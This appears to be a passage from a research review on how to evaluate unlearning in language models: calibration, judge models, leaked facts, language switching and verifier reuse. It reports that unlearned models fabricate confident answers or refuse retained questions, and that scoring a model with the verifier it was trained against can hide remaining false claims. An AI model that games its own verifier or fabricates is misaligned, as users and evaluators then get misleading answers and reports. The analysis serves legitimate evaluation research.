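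Calibration usually improved, but the ranking of right answers above wrong ones often did not. Across 12 comparisons, the Brier score improved in 10 and AUROC in 4. On GPQA, a very hard science test, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 24.7%. For a probe that reads the activations after the answer, training on the unlearned copy lowered ECE from 0.551 to 0.306, but AUROC also fell from 0.685 to 0.532, so the probe barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A constant prediction of 25% on this test would have had an ECE close to 0 and a Brier score of 0.19, compared with the probe's Brier score of 0.320, but choosing that constant requires knowing the model's accuracy first.

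Hager and colleagues also compared unlearning methods on a smaller Llama model. The probe's calibration error was 0.230 without unlearning, 0.077 with GA, 0.172 with RMU and 0.266 with NPO. These errors concern predictions about the original model's answers, and the unlearned copy doesn't answer the test questions, so GA's low error doesn't show that it has the mildest side effects. Hager and colleagues also kept the changes small and stopped training early, whereas the suppression models that Gu and colleagues tested were badly damaged.

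The study suggests that mild unlearning produces activations that resemble natural doubt, so a probe might flag an unlearned model's made-up answers even when their wording shows no doubt. To find out, a tester would have to apply the probe to the unlearned model itself and check its predictions against that model's answers.

### Retained questions before and after unlearning

The most direct test for side effects would be to measure a language model's ECE on the same retained questions before and after unlearning. Published measurements of this kind are very rare, if any exist.

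The closest evidence comes from classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed classes. *Delete and Retain* (2025) tests a method for making a document classifier forget one class. It measures confidence as the probability of a given label minus that of the strongest alternative, so values near 1 mean near-total confidence. After unlearning, the classifier was still confident and correct on the retained classes, but it also confidently gave wrong labels to documents from the removed class. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), by contrast, unlearned models were much less confident in their wrong labels for removed classes than in their correct labels for retained examples. Even in this simple setting, whether unlearning leads to confident errors seems to depend on the method or the data. These experiments can't measure refusals, because a classifier always outputs a label.

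A test on language models would need the original model's ECE as a baseline, because models can be badly calibrated even before unlearning. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that UnifiedQA, then a leading question-answering model, had an ECE above 0.2 on one test. The tester should also use the same temperature before and after unlearning. A new temperature for the unlearned model could remove the overconfidence that the test is meant to detect, but users would still get the model without that correction.

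### Does calibration make sense on forgotten questions?

On a four-option question about forgotten material, a model with no knowledge should assign each option a probability of about 25% and be right about 25% of the time, so its ECE would be close to zero. A model that has forgotten nothing can also have an ECE of zero, if it is 80% confident and right 80% of the time. ECE on these questions is therefore meaningful only together with accuracy. When accuracy is near chance, a high ECE means the model is confident in its false answers.

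Open questions have no fixed chance level. A model that has unlearned an author's birthplace will almost never guess it, so its confidence in any particular place should be low. If it names a place with 80% confidence every time and is never right, its ECE is 0.80. AUROC is of little use here because the model gives hardly any right answers to rank.

Researchers who want an unlearned model to match a retain-only model would instead compare the two models' confidence. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies this idea to images. A classifier retrained without some randomly chosen pictures should be as confident about them as about other pictures it has never seen. It can still recognize most of them because it learned the same categories from other pictures. A language model can't infer an invented person's birthplace from facts about other people, so well-calibrated confidence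 would be low.

Yet retain-only models can also be overconfident. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small language models the birthplaces of invented people, each born in one of 12 cities. A model that had never learned a person's birthplace and spread its probability evenly across the cities would give the right one a probability of 1/12, which is a natural log probability of −2.5. Kaleem's retain-only models averaged −9.0 and −11.4. They probably often gave a wrong city a high probability, so a high ECE on forgotten questions is not necessarily a result of unlearning.

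NPO lowered the smaller model's average much further, to between −33 and −36. Part of the fall was general damage, because NPO also lowered the right city's log probability by 10 to 17 for people whom no model had been taught about. But the fall was larger for the forgotten people in every unlearned model. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found a smaller gap of the same kind in models that passed a common test of forgetting. Those models gave the forgotten facts a log probability 2.82 below the never-taught level, which makes the facts about 17 times less probable.

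These probabilities revealed a difference that accuracy could not. Kaleem unlearned some of the models with their lower layers frozen, so the facts certainly remained inside. These models had almost the same accuracy on the forgotten people as the retain-only models, but gave the right city a far lower probability. Someone who can read the probabilities can even use such a low value to identify the right city, just as they can identify the right answer in a multiple-choice test if a model reliably avoids it.

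## Having another model judge the answers

A confidence score doesn't show whether a model's answer is true, false or a refusal. Determining that requires reading the answer, and benchmarks produce thousands of answers, so many researchers use a judge model, a second language model that receives each answer with instructions for labeling it.

To judge well, a model needs the question, the answer and a reference answer. It uses the question to check whether the answer is relevant and the reference to check whether it is correct. Without a reference, it couldn't check answers about TOFU's authors, because those authors are invented. If it has separate labels for correct, false, refusing and incoherent answers, it can tell the two side effects apart and also detect collapse.

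### A leaked fact with low scores

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that the usual scores can be badly misleading. They used negative preference optimization (NPO) to make a small Llama model forget 10% of TOFU's authors, then asked it what language one of them, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, typically writes her books in. The model correctly replied, "She mainly writes in English," revealing a fact it should have forgotten.

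The scores suggested otherwise. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, and the truth score (1 minus the truth ratio) from 0.63 to 0.34. The table compares the model's reply with three imagined ones.

| Answer | ROUGE-L recall | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|
| She mainly writes in English. | 0.20 | right |
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in Mandarin to reach a global audience. | 0.92 | false |
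| I don't know. | 0 | refusal |
| always always always always | 0 | incoherent |

As in the example of Yevgeny Grimkov's novels, word overlap favors the false answer over the right one. The labels separate all four answers.

Li and colleagues attribute the leak to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so when training makes the original sentence less probable, other answers become more probable, mainly those that were already likely, such as rewordings of the same fact.

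One right answer is weak evidence of memory, though, because English is an easy guess and a model that had never read about this author might have made it too. A tester can allow for lucky guesses by having the same judge grade a retain-only model's answers and comparing the two models' shares of right answers. The truth score was also less misleading than the other two, since a value of 0.34 means a truth ratio of 0.66, so the model still favored the right answer over the false ones.

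Li and colleagues' judge rates each answer from 0 to 5 for naturalness and for how far it departs from the original answer, instead of using the four labels. The leaked fact should score high on naturalness and low on departure. Another of their examples, in which a model trained with gradient ascent (GA) repeats "always" over and over, should score low on naturalness and high on departure. The ratings can therefore detect leaks and collapse, but they can't separate false answers from refusals. A refusal and a fluent false answer should both score high on both ratings, because naturalness doesn't depend on whether the content is true.

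### Judges that see only the answer

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, use labels that come closer to separating the two. They made four models forget the Harry Potter books or facts about US senators from 2000 to 2010, and sorted the answers into three categories:

- factual recall, which correctly reproduces the forgotten material
- non-factual content, which is plausible but wrong
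- hallucination, which is fabricated, unrelated to the subject or incoherent

There is no category for refusals, and gibberish shares one with fabrication.

Three small OpenAI models judged every answer, and a fourth was used only when no two of them agreed. Shah and colleagues adjusted the judges' instructions using labels from four people. They report that the judges agreed on their top two categories in 98% of cases. Given how the fourth model was used, this apparently means that at least two of the three judges named the same two categories, but three judges choosing at random would do so 78% of the time if the order of the categories didn't matter. The judges may also agree with each other but not with people, because models from one company may make the same mistakes. Shah and colleagues chose judges from several model generations to reduce this risk, but acknowledge that some bias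 may remain.

A larger problem is that, under the printed instructions, the judge receives only the answer, without the question or a reference, and must estimate what percentage of it is factual, non-factual or hallucinated. It has to rely on what it learned in training. A small model can probably check claims about Harry Potter, but it may not be able to check how a particular senator voted in 2003. The judge also can't tell whether a true statement answers the question. If a user asks which Hogwarts house Draco Malfoy was in and the model replies that he attended Hogwarts, the judge could rate the reply as fully factual, although it doesn't name the house.

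The printed instructions also define the categories differently from the main text. They use "non-factual" for subjective or unverifiable answers and "hallucinated" for fabricated or false ones. A plausible false answer is therefore non-factual by the main text's definition but hallucinated by the instructions. A refusal would probably count as non-factual under the instructions, but the judge could reasonably choose another category.

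Shah and colleagues measured how closely each prompt's facts are connected to others, using a score that rises when the prompt names more people, places or events central to the subject. Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores got more factual answers and fewer hallucinations. The main finding is that this pattern weakened after WHP, which trains the model to give generic continuations of the texts it should forget, and reversed after GA with a penalty for drifting on retained text. In their statistical model of hallucinations, the score's coefficient was −0.87 before unlearning, −0.24 after WHP and +0.58 after GA, where a positive value means that prompts with higher scores got more hallucinations.

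Shah and colleagues conclude that after GA, the prompts most likely to lose their factual answer are also the most likely to get a confident fabrication instead. The loss of factual answers is well supported, since it appeared in all eight combinations of model and subject. The confident fabrication is less certain, because the hallucination category includes gibberish, which GA often produces. The models kept 93 to 95% of their general ability, but they could still have produced gibberish on the questions they were trained to forget.

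They also rewrote prompts to change the score. In one case, they changed a sentence about Hermione casting a spell to protect her friends so that it named the spell, two of the friends and the place. After such changes, factual recall under WHP rose from 0.11 to 0.69. Some of this rise may come from models repeating facts from the new prompts, which a judge can't detect unless it is given the prompt. Repetition doesn't explain why recall fell from 0.13 to 0.04 under GA, so the difference between the two methods is probably real.

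### An entailment classifier and 381 hand-labeled answers

A small classifier can judge answers instead of a large chat model. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, use an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another. They wanted models to stop presenting two political narratives as credible: that NATO expansion forced Russia into its war against Ukraine, and that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. The classifier compares each answer with short statements that endorse, mention or reject the narrative. It needs no reference answer because it checks what the answer supports, not whether the answer is true.

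To measure the classifier's errors, one person labeled 381 answers that the models had given before unlearning. The narrative was dominant in 257 answers and one possible explanation among others in 90, and the model rejected it in 34. Makovska and Fletcher report the classifier's precision and recall.

| Answers the classifier should flag | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative dominant (strict target) | 257 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
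| Narrative dominant or included (broad target) | 347 | 0.954 | 0.720 |

The classifier's precision of 0.954 on the broad target is not far above the 0.911 that flagging every answer would have given, because 91% of the answers belonged to that target. On the strict target, its precision of 0.740 is also not far above the 0.675 from flagging everything.

The judge model flagged 262 answers. The narrative was dominant in 194 of them, included in 56 and rejected in 12. The judge wrongly flagged 12 of the 34 answers that rejected the narrative, or 35%. Such errors matter more after unlearning, because the model should reject or avoid the narrative much more often if unlearning worked.

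The calibration may not apply to unlearned models. On direct questions about the NATO narrative, the share of flagged answers fell from about 66% to 17% after unlearning. Even if every unlearned answer had rejected the narrative, a 35% error rate would have left more than 17% flagged. The classifier's error rate therefore probably changed along with the style of the answers. To measure it, someone would have to label a sample of answers from the unlearned models too.

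A separate program looks for empty, unfinished and repetitive answers. Makovska and Fletcher combine its results with the classifier's in one score:

SCE = s · (1 − g)²

Here s is the proportional fall in the number of answers that reproduce the narrative, and g is the share of degraded answers. On the direct NATO questions, s was 0.743 and g was 0.136, so SCE was 0.555. The score is meant to help developers choose when to stop training. Early in training the models still reproduced the narratives, and later the improvement often came from broken or repetitive answers. The best versions usually came between these stages.

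SCE can't detect excessive refusal. A model that politely refused every question would have an s of 1 and a g of 0, which is a perfect score. Makovska and Fletcher regard refusals as a failure and track them separately, so a reader needs both the SCE and the refusal figures.

Invented content doesn't lower the score either. In one test they replaced the countries' names with letters and asked Gemma, an open model from Google, what had forced State B into conflict with State C. The original model responded with a request for context. After NPO, it answered that State C had refused to let State B search its ambassador's premises. Nothing in the question supports this, but the answer doesn't contain the target narrative, so the classifier is unlikely to flag it.

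### Rating how well a refusal fits

Chen and colleagues, who tested models that also read images, give their judge all three texts. For each answer about a forgotten person, GPT-4o-mini receives the question, the answer and the correct answer. It then rates Contextual Refusal, which is how well the model admits that it lacks the information, and Forgetfulness, which is how well it avoids revealing the fact. Their instructions lead to roughly these scores:

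| Answer | Contextual Refusal | Forgetfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal that fits the question | 5 | 5 |
| Generic refusal | 3–4 | 5 |
| Invented answer | 1–2 | 5 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |

A model that invents answers and a model that refuses can both score 5 on Forgetfulness, but Contextual Refusal distinguishes them. The judge also rates naturalness, which would help detect gibberish, but Chen and colleagues don't report that rating in their results.

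The FASD paper's most useful result on fabrication comes from removing the part of the method that teaches the model to refuse. The remaining training only made the forgotten facts less probable and preserved other knowledge. This model scored 4.88 on Forgetfulness but 1.09 on Contextual Refusal, so it rarely revealed the fact and usually guessed instead. With the full method, the scores were 4.90 and 4.42.

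On multiple-choice questions, the model that guessed picked the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 64% for the original model. It apparently retained many of the facts but wrote something else when there was no list to choose from. This would fit with suppression having trained the model to fabricate, but the evidence is only suggestive because the open and multiple-choice questions were not the same.

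The judge can't detect masked knowledge because it reads only the tested model's answers. The version of FASD that only masks knowledge still scored 4.10 on Contextual Refusal and 4.90 on Forgetfulness.

Each of these scores is an average over only 50 answers. One version without a safeguard against relearning the forgotten names scored 4.50 on Contextual Refusal, slightly better than the full method's 4.42. That difference is four points in total, so a single answer rated 5 instead of 1 could account for it. A smaller model scored 5.00 on both ratings, but this doesn't show that it never fabricates. A model that fabricates 5% of its answers has an 8% chance of giving 50 answers with no fabrications.

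Chen and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the main judge so that their scores could be compared with an earlier method's. They also describe checks by people and by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, but they report only GPT-4o-mini's scores. Without the other scores, a reader can't tell whether a better judge would find fabrications that GPT-4o-mini missed.

### Training and testing with the same verifier

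A judge's mistakes do more damage when the judge has also guided the unlearning. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to decide what a model should unlearn:

1. The model answers questions that are likely to make it hallucinate.
2. A search system retrieves passages from trusted texts, and the verifier rates how well they support each short stretch of the answer.
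3. The method marks stretches that have little support and whose wording is unstable when the model runs several times with small random changes.
4. It finds the 1% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to those stretches and trains small controls that weaken them.

Zhang and colleagues then report a hallucination rate, the share of the text that the same verifier flags as unsupported. The model is therefore scored by the verifier it was trained against. Suppose the model makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and the verifier flags 150 of the false ones. If unlearning removes everything that the verifier flags, the measured rate falls to zero while 50 false claims remain. The verifier may also flag true claims because the search missed the evidence for them. Unlearning would then remove true statements, and the score would improve.

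Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may reflect one verifier's judgments, and they also evaluate the answers with other verifiers. If the rate falls by about the same amount under a verifier not used in training, the improvement is unlikely to be an artifact of one verifier's judgments. But if the new verifier relies on the same retrieved passages, missing evidence will cause errors in both.

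Their main results use standard benchmark scores instead, which are less exposed to the problem. Their method also depends only partly on the verifier. When they removed the evidence check and used only the instability of the wording, their combined TOFU score for forgetting and utility on the 10% forget set fell from 0.770 to 0.751. However, this score doesn't measure how many false claims the model still makes.

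### Right answers in the wrong language

A multilingual judge can correct an error that reference matching makes after some unlearning runs. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people and wrote seven questions about each in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They trained two models on all the answers until the models could answer almost perfectly. They then used GA and gradient difference, with only English training data, to make the models forget some of the people.

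One of the models, Qwen2, then scored 0.00 on English questions about both the forgotten people and the people it should have remembered. It was answering in Chinese. The scores compare each answer with a reference in the language of the question, so a correct Chinese answer to an English question scores zero, and the switch to Chinese looks like total collapse.

Hwang and colleagues measured this language confusion by splitting answers into overlapping sequences of three to six words and checking the language of each. When the questions were in English, German or Russian, 100% of the sequences were in a different language from the question. For Korean questions, 96% were. Questions in Chinese gave a better idea of what the model still knew. Its ROUGE-L score on them was 0.64 for the people it was meant to forget and 0.86 for the others, so much of the information had survived.

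The effect varies by model. The other model, Llama 2, works mainly in English, and less than 1% of its sequences were in the wrong language. Qwen2 had also memorized the same facts in five languages before unlearning, which may have made switching languages easier.

Hwang and colleagues recommend measures that compare meaning across languages, such as a judge model. On forgotten questions, the judge would correctly mark the fact as leaked. On retained questions, it should record the language as well as the content, because a correct answer in Chinese is no use to someone who reads only English. Refusal counts have the same problem, since a list of English phrases won't match a refusal written in Chinese.

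### Judging retained questions too

Most of these judges score only answers about forgotten material, so they can detect fabrications and leaks but not unwarranted refusals. For example, Chen and colleagues' judge gave a perfect 5.00 on both ratings to the version of FASD that refused every question about retained material.

The other studies check kept knowledge without showing what the model writes. Makovska and Fletcher measured how probable the original answers to unrelated questions remained. For a Taiwanese version of Gemma that had unlearned the Taiwan narrative, SCE was a perfect 1.000 in English. But the model's perplexity on the unrelated answers, which rises as they become less probable, had gone from about 2 to 220, while its MMLU score had fallen by only about one point. The model may have been refusing the unrelated questions, answering them falsely or wording its answers differently,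 and a judge could have determined which.

Zhang and colleagues measure a win rate for helpfulness on harmless requests after safety unlearning. The original model scored 100.0, compared with 95.4 after their method and 88.6 after gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting. A lower win rate shows that the answers got worse, but the cause could be refusals, false statements or poor writing.

Yuan and colleagues check whether answers about retained authors follow from the reference, which is the closest to what is needed among the studies discussed so far. This check can reveal made-up additions, but it gives each answer only a pass or fail, with no separate label for refusals.

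The four labels would work just as well on retained questions that the original model answered correctly. The shares of false answers and refusals would then measure the two side effects directly.

As with phrase matching, the judge's mistakes matter most when side effects are rare. If the judge wrongly labels 3% of right answers as false, a model that answers 400 questions correctly will seem to have made up 12 of them. The tester can estimate this error by having people check a sample of answers from every label, including those judged right. The sample should come from the unlearned model, because its answers may be worded very differently from the original model's.
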